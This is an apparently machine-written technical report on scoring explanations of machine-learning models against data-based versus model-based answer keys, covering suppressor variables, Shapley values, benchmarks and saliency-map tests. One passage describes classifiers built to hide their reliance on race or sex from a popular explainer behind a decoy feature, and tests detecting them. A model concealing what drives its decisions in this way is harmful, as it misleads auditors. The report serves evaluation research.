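# Scoring explanations of AI models against the data instead of the model

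## What an explanation is compared with

Machine-learning models, such as neural networks, learn their behaviour from examples, and nobody writes down the rules they end up following. Interpretability, also known as explainable AI, is the field that tries to recover those rules, or at least the ones behind a given output. It uses explainers, which are methods, programs or other models that take a trained model and produce an explanation of it. The explanation may be a ranking of the facts that drove a loan decision, a map over the pixels of a photograph, a diagram of a network's parts or a sentence in English.

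Explainers often disagree. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four common ones to a neural network's classification of a patient as diabetic and got four different accounts of which measurements mattered. One ranked a family history score first, while another ranked glucose first. Machine learning researchers usually settle such disagreements with a benchmark, a fixed test that produces a score. A benchmark for explainers needs a reference explanation to count as correct. The source of that reference matters because many references describe the data the model learned from, and the model may have learned something else.

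### The parts of a benchmark

Write f for the trained model, x for an input and f(x) for the model's output on it. An explainer E takes the model and the input and returns an explanation, E(f, x). In the commonest case this is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. The answer key k assigns to each input the explanation that the benchmark treats as correct, k(x). A similarity function s then compares the two, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, and the explainer's score is the average over N test inputs:

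score(E) = (1/N) · Σ s(E(f, xᵢ), k(xᵢ))

The similarity function may be the share of top-ranked features that the two lists have in common, the overlap between two image regions, or a correlation between rankings.

The explainer receives the model f, but the answer key k(x) depends only on the input, so explanations of two models that work in quite different ways are scored against the same key. This is a data-based answer key, meaning one derived from the dataset, its labels or human annotation without looking inside the model. A model-based answer key would be k(f, x), and would change whenever the way the model works changed.

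A similarity function can miss a difference between two models even when explanations are compared with the models' own weights. Rawal and colleagues consider models that multiply two inputs by fixed weights and add the results. One model has weights 0.99 and 0.01, and another has 0.99 and 0.98. The first model's output depends almost entirely on its first input, while the second's depends about equally on both. Measures that compare only the order and signs of the weights give any explanation the same score for both models.

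### Where answer keys come from

Some keys come from the rule that generated the labels. The experimenter writes a formula, computes labels from it, trains a model on the labeled data and uses the formula's inputs as the key. For instance, each item in a dataset called "orange skin" has ten random numbers and the label depends on the squares of four of them, so the key lists those four.

Other answer keys come from people, who mark the words or image regions that they think justify a label. Often the benchmark instead reuses existing object outlines or bounding boxes.

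A planted pattern is a feature that the experimenter adds to the data so that it predicts the label, such as a small trigger image in the corner of a photograph. The experimenter then compares the explanation with the pattern's location.

Finally, an explanation can be compared with the model's own mechanism. It may be known because the model is simple enough to read, or because someone built the model to a known design, as with transformers compiled from written programs. Otherwise, the experimenter can remove part j of the input, run the model again and take the change in output, f(x) − f(x without j), as the importance of that part.

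Data-based keys are very common. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 119 works that compare explanations with a reference from a dataset, 69 using human annotation and 50 using synthetic data. The review separates plausibility, the match with what people expect, from fidelity, the match with the model, which this report calls faithfulness. It accepts a synthetic dataset as a way to measure fidelity if the data allow exactly one rationale for the label. Both kinds of key assume that a model that gets the answers right does so for the expected reason, or, as the German research centre DFKI puts it on its website about these metrics, that "accurate model predictions imply alignment with the intended rationale".

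### Two questions about a key

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to distrust scoring explanations against a key. First, several rationales may produce the same correct labels, and a trained model may have learned only one of them, or it may be a weak predictor that uses something else entirely. Second, some keys are so easy that a trivial baseline, such as choosing parts at random, recovers them. For any benchmark, we should therefore ask whether the model computes what the key describes and whether someone could guess the key without the model.

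The second question matters because some competitors, which may be called dataset describers, produce output that depends on the data and not on the model. A dataset describer may be a deliberate model-free baseline, which is not given the trained model, or a respected explainer that receives the model but in effect makes no use of it.

| Does f compute what k describes? | Can k be guessed without f? | What the score means |
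|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The benchmark works |
| Yes | Yes | Accurate explainers and dataset describers tie |
| No | Yes | Dataset describers win |
| No | No | The score is noise |

*Pando* (2026) is a benchmark designed so that an interpretability tool can raise an agent's score only by adding information about the particular model being tested. The experimenters train each language model to follow its own randomly drawn decision-tree rule over ten named fields. An agent then has to predict the model's decisions on new inputs, with or without the help of a tool. Because the rule is random, the agent can't guess it from knowledge of the world. The design is also meant to prevent the agent from recovering the rule from a record of the model's inputs and outputs alone.

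An explainer and a method that ignores the model are likely to tie when the data force the model to use an obvious feature. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses images that each show one of six geometric shapes on a busy background, with backgrounds drawn from the same distribution for every shape. Only the shape distinguishes the classes, so an accurate model has to use it, and the shape's location is a sound answer key. But a program that detects shapes without using the model would draw much the same map, so a high score on these images does not establish that an explainer is good.

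In a dataset of bird photographs where one species always sits in trees, a model may classify that species by the trees. If explanations are scored against the outline of the bird, an explainer that correctly highlights the trees gets a low score, and anything that picks out the foreground object, perhaps even a plain edge detector, scores higher. This is the worst of the four cases for a reader of the results, because the scores are stable and repeatable but rank incorrect explanations above correct ones.

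The last row covers a rarer case, in which an experimenter draws a random rule for each model but training fails to teach the models those rules. An accurate explainer reports what the models actually do, which does not match the answer key. An explainer that only describes the dataset has no information about the rules either, so any difference between the two scores is due to chance.

### An invented example

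The answers can fall between yes and no, as this example with made-up numbers shows. Each item in a dataset has two yes-or-no features, A and B. The label always equals A, and B agrees with A on 95% of the items. Ten models trained on this dataset all reach at least 95% accuracy, but six rely on A and four rely on B. The explainer must name the feature each model relies on, and the answer key, which comes from the rule that generated the labels, is always A.

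| Explainer | Scored against the key | Scored against the models |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 60% |
| Names the feature each model uses | 60% | 100% |

The explainer that never looks at a model scores 40 points higher than the one that is right about every model, which gets a mediocre score. Nothing in the benchmark's output would show that this ranking is wrong.

The obvious fixes help only a little. DFKI passes on a recommendation to score explanations only where the model's prediction is correct and confident. But the four models that rely on B are correct on 95% of the items, and on all of those items the key is still wrong about what they rely on. Another fix is to accept several keys, as Agarwal and colleagues do where more than one rationale is valid, and score an explanation against whichever key it matches best. If both A and B count as correct, both explainers score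 100%, so the accurate one no longer loses, but the benchmark can't be used to distinguish them. A stricter accuracy threshold, say 98%, would exclude the models that rely on B. That works if the experimenter already knows about B and how often it agrees with A, which is rare with a real dataset.

Researchers call the existence of many equally good but different models the Rashomon effect, and a collection of such models a Rashomon set. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on the same data, changing only sources of chance such as the initial weights or the order of the examples. They then compared the feature attributions of pairs of models that gave the same answer to the same input. Models of similar accuracy often differed in their top features, and on tabular data different initial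 weights generally produced the least agreement. This evidence is partly circular, because the comparison relied on four explainers and the accuracy of explainers is what is in dispute. Apicella and colleagues also make no causal claim about the networks' inner workings. Still, the results make it hard to assume that equally accurate models reach their answers for the same reasons.

A fixed key also creates a bad incentive. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explainer does best against such a key by giving the same explanation for every model in the set. Yet people often want explanations to help them choose between equally accurate models, for example to avoid one that relies on race or sex.

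### Truth about the data and truth about the model

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two notions of ground truth, or correct reference. The first is the set of features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data. The second is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, including any spurious ones. The paper adopts the second and criticises several earlier benchmarks for tabular data because they set the ground truth without reference to the model.

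Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get their own keys from interventions. They start from FunnyBirds, an existing set of computer-drawn birds made of parts such as beaks, wings and feet. To measure how much the wings matter to a classifier, the experimenter removes them from the picture and records how far the classifier's output falls. The training images already include birds with parts missing, so a wingless bird is similar to what the model was trained on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the method to silhouettes, time series and tables. Their time-series model is poor, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.63. The key is still valid because it records what the model does, including its mistakes, whereas a data-based key would be nearly useless for such a weak model.

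The choice of intervention can still favour one explainer. In the tabular test, each input takes values on a scale divided into 100 steps, and the intervention lowers one value by a single step. The change in output after so small a step is very nearly the slope of the model at that point, which is exactly what the gradient, the simplest explainer in the test, computes. The gradient reached a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, while the runner-up reached 0.78. Much of that lead comes from how the answer key was defined, because the key is based on the right model but measures only the effect of a tiny change.

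*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes the blame problem, which arises when an explanation scores badly and nobody can tell whether the explainer or the model failed. To illustrate it, Akhavan Rahnama trained a small neural network on synthetic data with two features, mapped the network's decisions and overlaid the answer key as arrows. In one dataset, the points fall into four clusters. The key gives the horizontal feature no importance for the top-left cluster, but the network's nearest decision boundary separates the points along just that feature. An explainer that correctly reported the horizontal feature would therefore lose marks.

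A plot like this shows that such disagreement can happen, but not how common it is. The same uncertainty applies to high scores. In the A/B example, the explainer that always answers "A" receives undeserved credit, and researchers have less reason to investigate a success than a failure.

Akhavan Rahnama's preferred remedy is to test explainers on models that people can read. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. The products for a given input can serve as the correct explanation of that input's prediction, so any mismatch is an error in the explainer's output. However, explainers are meant for models that nobody can read, and success on a logistic regression may not carry over to a large network.

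### Doing without a key

Another objection to model-based keys is older and more sweeping. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, rejects scoring by object location because that method uses the input and the label but ignores the model. It adds that a true key would itself be a good explanation, so anyone who had one would not need an explainer, and calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Akhavan Rahnama describes it as a contradiction, asking why a model should be called a black box if the correct importance scores can be extracted from it.

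The objection is right about the models that people most want to understand, but a test can use other models. A laboratory can check a thermometer in boiling water, where it already knows the temperature, and then use it elsewhere. It must then defend the step from the test case to the real one. An answer key can also be much smaller than a full explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that a language model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters. That experiment shows whether the names matter, but not how the network processes them. Karvonen and colleagues ask explainers to help predict the results of such experiments. They concede that the predictions have no use in themselves, since anyone with access to the model could run the experiment. The test is a proxy for explanations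 that nobody can check so directly.

Rawal and colleagues instead score explanations without an answer key. Their method, AXE, assumes that a good explanation names the features that best predict the model's output. For each input, AXE finds the items in the dataset that are most similar to it, comparing only the few features that the explanation ranks highest, and looks up the model's output for each item. The score is the share of inputs for which the majority output among these neighbours matches the model's output on the original input. Since AXE predicts the model's outputs and not the true labels, a different model can lead to a different score.

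AXE was tested on models designed to mislead a popular explainer. Each model bases its decisions on a protected attribute such as race or sex, but is built to behave differently on unusual inputs so that the explainer identifies a harmless decoy feature instead. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, AXE always scored the explanation naming the protected attribute above the one naming the decoy. Two established metrics, which alter features and measure the change in output, did so in seven and three cases respectively. These metrics probe the model with the same sort of artificial inputs as the explainers do, so the same model can mislead both.

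AXE would also rank the two explainers correctly in the A/B example, though narrowly. For a model that relies on B, the explanation "B" recovers every output, and the explanation "A" recovers about 95% of them, because the two features agree that often. Averaged over the ten models, the accurate explainer would score 100% and the one that always gives "A" about 98%, so the accurate explainer would lead by about two points instead of trailing by 40.

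That gap shrinks as A and B agree more often, and if they agreed on every item, both explainers would score 100%. Rawal and colleagues accept this on principle because they think an explanation should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the data. Someone who needs to know what the model will do when A and B disagree needs to test it differently, by changing A, leaving B alone and running the model again.

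## A linear model with a noise-cancelling input, and the case for scoring against the data

Much of the trouble so far comes from not knowing what a trained model has learned. If a model is small enough, anyone can see what it has learned by reading its formula, yet researchers still disagree about the correct explanation of a model with only two inputs.

Suppose a label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An instrument measures y but adds noise h, a random number from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), so its reading is x1 = y + h. A second instrument picks up only the noise, so x2 = h. The model subtracts one reading from the other:

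f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2 = y + h − h = y

This model is always right. A classifier with only the first reading would have to guess y from the reading's sign, and would be right about 84% of the time, because noise flips the sign in the other 16% of cases. A classifier with only the second reading could do no better than chance, since h is independent of y.

Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target on its own but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure varies with age. A model that corrects for age will then diagnose the disease better, even though age alone doesn't help predict who has it. Should an explanation of that model list age as important,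 and should an explanation of f list x2?

### Dividing the credit

Shapley values are a popular kind of feature attribution, borrowed from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output on one item and its average output. A value function v(S) gives the output to expect when someone knows only the inputs in the set S. Inputs join the set one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in v when it joins. The Shapley value averages this credit over every possible order. With two inputs there are two orders, so the value for x1 is

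φ1 = ½ [v({x1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({x1, x2}) − v({x2})]

and the formula for φ2 swaps the two inputs. The values always add up to the payoff.

This leaves open what it means not to know an input. The interventional value function keeps the known inputs fixed and fills in the others with values from the whole dataset, whether or not the combination is realistic. The conditional value function fills them in only from cases that share the known values. With E for an average and capital letters for random draws, the definitions are:

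- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

An item with y = 1 and h = −0.5 has x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5. The model's output is 1 and its average output is 0, so the difference to divide between the two inputs is 1.

Under the interventional definition, knowing x1 gives an expected output of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because x2 averages zero. Likewise, knowing x2 gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. Each input adds 0.5 whether it joins first or second, so each gets 0.5.

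Under the conditional definition, x2 alone gives no information about y, so the expected output stays at 0. Knowing that x1 = 0.5 makes y = 1 more likely than y = −1, with odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the expected output is tanh(0.5), or about 0.46. Therefore φ1 = ½(0.46) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.73, and φ2 = ½(0) + ½(1 − 0.46) = 0.27.

The same calculation for other amounts of noise shows how far the two definitions can diverge:

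| Noise h (with y = 1) | x1, x2 | Interventional φ1, φ2 | Conditional φ1, φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| −2 | −1, −2 | −1.00, 2.00 | 0.12, 0.88 |

When h = 0, the interventional version gives x2 no credit because x2 equals its average. The conditional version still gives it some credit because learning that there was no noise removes the remaining doubt about y. When h = −2, the first reading points to the wrong label and the second corrects it, so both versions give x2 most of the credit.

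In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a range of other explainers on a more general version of this problem, where the noise in the two inputs only has to be correlated. Gradients, both kinds of Shapley value and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input, also assign importance to the suppressor. The best possible model may give the suppressor more than twice the weight of the informative input. The few methods that assigned it exactly zero importance all used correlations in the training data.

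### The case for leaving x2 out

Haufe, Wilming and their co-workers regard this credit as a mistake. They propose the Statistical Association Property, which requires that any input an explainer gives non-zero importance have a statistical association with the target. An explainer may still leave out an associated input. For the two-instrument problem, the answer key is therefore x1 alone.

Their main reason is that people read explanations as facts about the world. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees sex highlighted may conclude that it affects the risk of disease. A clinician who already knows that a highlighted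 variable is unrelated to the disease may instead reject a good model. Haufe and colleagues point out the same problem in hiring, where a model may put weight on a protected attribute to remove its influence from other inputs.

They also question what it means for a model to "use" an input. In the two-instrument problem, a change in the noise moves both readings together and leaves the output unchanged. The output equals y and is statistically independent of x2, so it is odd to say that the decision is based on x2.

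Haufe and colleagues also reject the usual tests of faithfulness as a way to judge explainers. A common test removes an input and measures how much worse the model gets. Removing x2 from f raises the average squared error from 0 to 1, and removing x1 raises it to 2. By this test, x2 is half as important as x1, so an explainer that credits x2 passes. Haufe and colleagues argue that such tests, like the explainers, fail to account for how the inputs depend on one another.

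### Two benchmarks that score association

Wilming, Budding and colleagues built a benchmark on this position using images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image is the sum of three parts: a signal pattern whose sign depends on the label, a distractor pattern of random strength, and noise that is correlated across pixels. The signal is in the upper left and lower left, and the distractor is in the upper left and upper right. The upper-right pixels therefore have the same role as x2, because a classifier can use them to subtract the distractor from the upper left. The answer key contains only the signal pixels.

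They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were nearly perfect at the highest strength. The main score was the AUROC, the chance that an explainer ranks a randomly chosen signal pixel above a randomly chosen pixel without signal. Guessing gives 0.5. LIME levelled off around 0.6, as did permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values and measures the loss of accuracy. SHAP, a widely used approximation of Shapley values, did moderately well. Four methods, including one called Pattern, came close to a perfect score.

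Pattern scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how far the two vary together. In the two-instrument problem, the scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, as the answer key requires. However, f equals y there, so each input has the same covariance with the label, which can be calculated without a model. The more accurate a classifier becomes, the closer Pattern comes to describing the dataset. Wilming and colleagues noticed a related problem in two of the other top methods, whose maps for a single image closely matched their average maps but barely resembled the image. They suggest that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps.

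Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) made the comparison with a model-free baseline explicit in a later benchmark, *GECOBench*. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. In one of the two resulting datasets, together called GECO, they changed every gendered word. In the other, which is harder to classify, they changed only the words that refer to the grammatical subject, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Aunt". A classifier has to identify the version, and the changed words are the answer key for scoring explanations.

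They trained the language model BERT on this task in four ways, updating different parts of the network each time. Accuracy was at least 98.7% with all gendered words changed and between 90.2% and 98.8% with only the subject words changed. An explainer's score was the share of its total attribution that fell on the changed words. Most explainers scored below 25% on the harder dataset, though many did better on the easier one. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, was the best explainer for BERT.

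None of the explainers beat a baseline that scores words by their covariance with the label and doesn't use BERT. One explainer roughly matched it, but only on a small network trained from scratch. This is to be expected when the answer key is a property of the data. The result can't show whether the explainers misreported which words BERT relied on or BERT relied on words outside the key.

There is a good argument that BERT must use some of the changed words, since the versions of a sentence differ only in those words and a classifier has to respond to them to tell the versions apart. But BERT may also need unchanged words. When a sentence mentions people of different genders, for example, a classifier for the harder dataset has to work out which one is the subject, and unchanged words help it do so. Like x2, these words have no association with the label but may be needed to interpret words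 that are associated with it. An explainer would lose points for correctly marking them.

Wilming and colleagues attribute part of the low scores to gender stereotypes that BERT learned before this training, and report that one explainer gave a high score to the name "Bella". If BERT responds to "Bella", that explanation is accurate, yet it counts as an error under the answer key. They don't expect any explainer to score perfectly, because they regard agreement with the data as only one of several goals.

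### The case for reporting x2

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a feature of an object in the world from the number someone enters into a program. The inputs of a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. This distinction is central to the dispute about x2. In the world, a change in the noise moves both readings and leaves f unchanged. But someone running the program can raise x2 by 1 without changing x1, and the output then falls by 1.

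The second kind of change can happen in practice because instruments break. If the second instrument gets stuck at zero, the model is left with x1 and its accuracy drops from 100% to 84%. If the instrument instead starts to pick up separate noise of the same strength, the output becomes y plus two unrelated noises, and its sign is right only about 76% of the time, which is worse than a classifier that never had the second instrument. An engineer whose explanation of f listed only x1 would have no reason to check the second instrument.

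For the same reason, Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional value function and reject the conditional one. Their example applies the model f(x1, x2) = x1 to data in which x2 always equals x1 and x1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The conditional version gives each input 0.25, although the model ignores x2, while the interventional version gives all 0.5 to x1. Rozenfeld (2024) agrees in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, arguing that the conditional version treats a correlation between inputs as if one input caused the other.

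Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the other side. They warn that explainers that assume independent inputs "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, and extend a common Shapley method to allow for dependence. Both groups are discussing the same software, whose designers defined the Shapley values conditionally but used the interventional calculation as a shortcut. Aas and colleagues try to correct the shortcut, but Janzing and colleagues think it was right and the definition was wrong.

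Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. They object, among other things, that conditional values depend on which inputs someone decides to count. Suppose a third instrument records an exact copy of x2 and the model ignores it, so the model's formula stays the same. On the item with h = −0.5, the conditional credit for x1 still rises from 0.73 to 0.82, and the two copies of the noise share the remaining 0.18. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason.

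Interventional values have the opposite weakness, because they depend on what the model does with inputs that never occur. In the two-instrument data, x1 − x2 is always +1 or −1, so a second model that outputs only the sign of x1 − x2 agrees with f on every possible item. But its interventional values for the same item are about 0.57 and 0.43 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, because the calculation also pairs readings that could not occur together. The two models' conditional values are identical. The deceptive models on which Rawal and colleagues tested AXE exploit this weakness of interventional values.

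So no version suits every purpose, but the objections are not equally serious for a benchmark. An explanation that relies on how the model responds to unrealistic inputs still describes the model. Credit for an input that the formula ignores comes from the data, so a model-based answer key would have to count it as an error.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application and supports each side with one experiment.

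The first experiment concerns people who have been refused a loan and want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and changed up to ten of them, in that order, to the average for all applicants. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This had to happen because, for a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, β(x − μ), which is how much the model's score changes when that feature moves to the average. The experiment therefore illustrates what interventional values measure but is not independent evidence for them. It also doesn't show whether these changes would reduce actual defaults, since a change that improves the score may leave the applicant no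 more able to repay.

The second experiment aimed to recover a mechanism in nature. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random. They simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 genes than interventional ones did, because they still give some credit to a gene that matters when the Lasso drops it in favour of a correlated neighbour. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment would want this, but it is false as a description of the Lasso, which doesn't use the dropped gene.

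Chen and colleagues then kept the interventional explainer and replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated inputs. This also recovered more of the 40 genes, and the elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation had taken six hours. The explainer's score rose because the model had changed. A data-based score always measures the model and the explainer together, which is fine for finding genes but misleading for ranking explainers.

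Being true to the data can mean two things. Chen and colleagues want to share credit among all inputs that carry information about the target, including those the model ignores. The Statistical Association Property denies credit to inputs that carry no such information, even if the model needs them. Conditional Shapley values suit the first aim but violate the property by giving x2 a value of 0.27.

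The property has a serious limit of its own. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin has any association with the label, so an explainer with the property must mark neither, although together they determine it completely. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that looking at one input at a time is not enough. (Their own example, the product of two coin flips scored 0 or 1, doesn't quite prove it, because each flip is associated with the product.)

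Martin and Haufe use causal knowledge to fix this. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both breakfast and diabetes raise glucose, so for a given glucose reading, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Ordinary Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates lowering the chance of diabetes, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit. Martin and Haufe's version gives breakfast no credit, because it measures what each input reveals about the target when someone intervenes to set the other inputs in the world, not just in the program.

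If we treat x2 as a cause of x1 in the two-instrument example, the formula gives 0.73 to x1 and 0 to x2 on the item with h = −0.5. These values no longer add up to the output of 1, because neither input gets credit for the part that depends on noise cancellation. The method also requires a causal diagram, which usually can't be derived from data alone. It is for questions about diabetes or y, and someone who has to maintain the model would still need to know about x2.

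### Choosing a target and naming the score

Explanations should be scored against the model when they are for a developer who wants to delete unused inputs, an engineer who wants to know which sensor failures matter, or an applicant who asks why a bank's program refused a loan. A scientist looking for genes or brain regions linked to a disease needs explanations scored against the data. Neither is enough for someone who wants to change the outcome, because an association doesn't show what would happen after a treatment. Haufe and colleagues say that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a physician and a developer, and that the developer may want to know every input the model uses.

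A physician deciding whether to trust a model may need both kinds of information. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining them by keeping only the inputs that are associated with the target and important to the model. For f, that would leave x1. Showing both lists seems better, because an input that is important to the model but not associated with the target is likely to be a suppressor, and the physician could then be told so.

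Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalise the point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods. They identify five choices that can affect an attribution: the value function, the reference input used for comparison, the path from the reference to the actual input, the way inputs are altered, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Two attributions can differ and both be correct if they use different references. For example, for the model x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but gives all of it to x2 when the reference is (1, 0).

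Whether x2 gets credit for f's output on a particular item can depend on the choice of reference. If we compare the item with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5 to one with the opposite label and the same noise, where x1 = −1.5 and x2 = −0.5, the output differs by 2, and all of the difference comes from x1. If the reference is (0, 0) instead, x1 and x2 each get a credit of 0.5. An explanation that gives x2 no credit can therefore be accurate about the model if it states which reference it uses.

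Benchmarks need the same openness about their answer keys. Suppose one uses x1 as the key and scores explainers, as GECO does, by the share of attribution that falls on it. One explainer reads off the size of the model's weights, and the other reports each input's covariance with the label and ignores the model. They explain f and a simpler model that uses only x1:

| Explainer | Score on f = x1 − x2 | Score on f = x1 |
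|---|---|---|
| Size of the model's weights | 50% | 100% |
| Covariance with the label | 100% | 100% |

The weights describe both models exactly, but they score half as high on the model with 100% accuracy as on the one with 84%. These scores correctly measure whether an explainer marks only inputs associated with the label. But if the benchmark's designers called them faithfulness scores, a developer might choose the covariance method to decide which inputs to delete, remove x2, and reduce the accuracy to 84% again.

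## Saliency maps, edge detectors and object outlines

When a model has only two inputs, anyone can compare an explanation with the model's formula. An image classifier may have millions of weights and thousands of input pixels, so nobody can tell from its formula which pixels matter. Researchers have often compared explanations with the position of the object in the picture instead. But a program without access to the classifier can often find the object too, much as the covariance baseline found gendered words without using BERT.

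### How explainers draw a map

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a map over its pixels. Write f(x) for the classifier's score for one class, such as "dog", on the image x. These are the most common ways to draw the map:

- The gradient, ∂f/∂x, shows how fast the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter.
- Gradient times input, x · ∂f/∂x, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
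- Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient between a reference image x̄, usually a black one, and the real image by the difference between the two: (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.
- Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network's layers but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and outputs zero otherwise.
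- GradCAM takes the last convolutional layer, where each channel records where some visual feature appears. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part.

The tests below also include two variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

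### Scoring a map by the object's position

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes several scores that use a bounding box, a rectangle someone drew around the object. In the pointing game, an explainer gets a hit if the most important pixel on its map lies inside the box. The energy-based version measures the share of the map's total importance that falls inside the box. A third score compares this box with a new one around the strongest region of the map, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together.

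A saliency map can get a good part of these scores without using a classifier. A map that gives every pixel the same importance gets an energy-based score of 40% when the box fills 40% of the image. *Score-CAM* (2019), which used this score to test a new explainer, left out images where the object fills more than half the picture, which limits the score a uniform map can get but doesn't bring it to zero.

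Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) tried a fixed box in the centre of every image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fixed box failed to locate the object in 46.3% of cases, compared with 41.7% for boxes drawn from the gradient and 36.9% for boxes from the paper's own explainer. The gradient boxes did less than five percentage points better than the fixed box, which uses neither the classifier nor the content of the image.

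An edge detector, a simple image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness, gives a better estimate of where the object is. If the object is in focus and the background is plain or blurred, most of the edges will be on the object.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) used two edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters, as model-free baselines. They generated small images of T-shaped and L-shaped figures on various backgrounds, trained three types of classifier to tell the classes apart and treated the figures' pixels as the correct explanation. They tested sixteen explainers and found that popular ones often did not do significantly better than the edge detectors or even random maps. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) later tested a new explainer on the same images. When the figures moved and rotated on a smooth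 background, it clearly beat the other explainers but did no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes did worse. The paper attributes this to the figures' sharp lines, which such filters find easily.

These results don't prove that the explainers were wrong about the classifiers. Clark and colleagues concede that a classifier may use only some of the figure's pixels, so one of their scores doesn't penalise an explainer for leaving out the rest. An edge detector traces the whole figure regardless of which pixels the classifier uses.

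*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that the most informative maps may be those that point outside the object's bounding box, because they can reveal that a classifier relies on the background. It still gives the pointing game a limited role, arguing that if existing explainers score highly, the classifier must rely largely on the objects themselves. But this follows only if the explainers' maps depend on the classifier, which the score can't show, since an edge detector could get the same score for any classifier. *Score-CAM* left Guided Backpropagation out of its comparison for this reason, saying that it "works similar to an edge detector".

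### Destroying what the network learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model. Neither test needs a known correct map to compare against. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be describing it.

They did this in two ways. In cascading randomization, they replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output, drew the map again, then replaced the next layer's weights as well, and so on down to the input. In layer-by-layer randomization, they replaced one layer's weights at a time and left the others unchanged.

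The largest network they used was Inception v3, which recognises objects in ImageNet photographs. They randomized it in 17 blocks. They also trained a small convolutional network and a plain fully connected one, each on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

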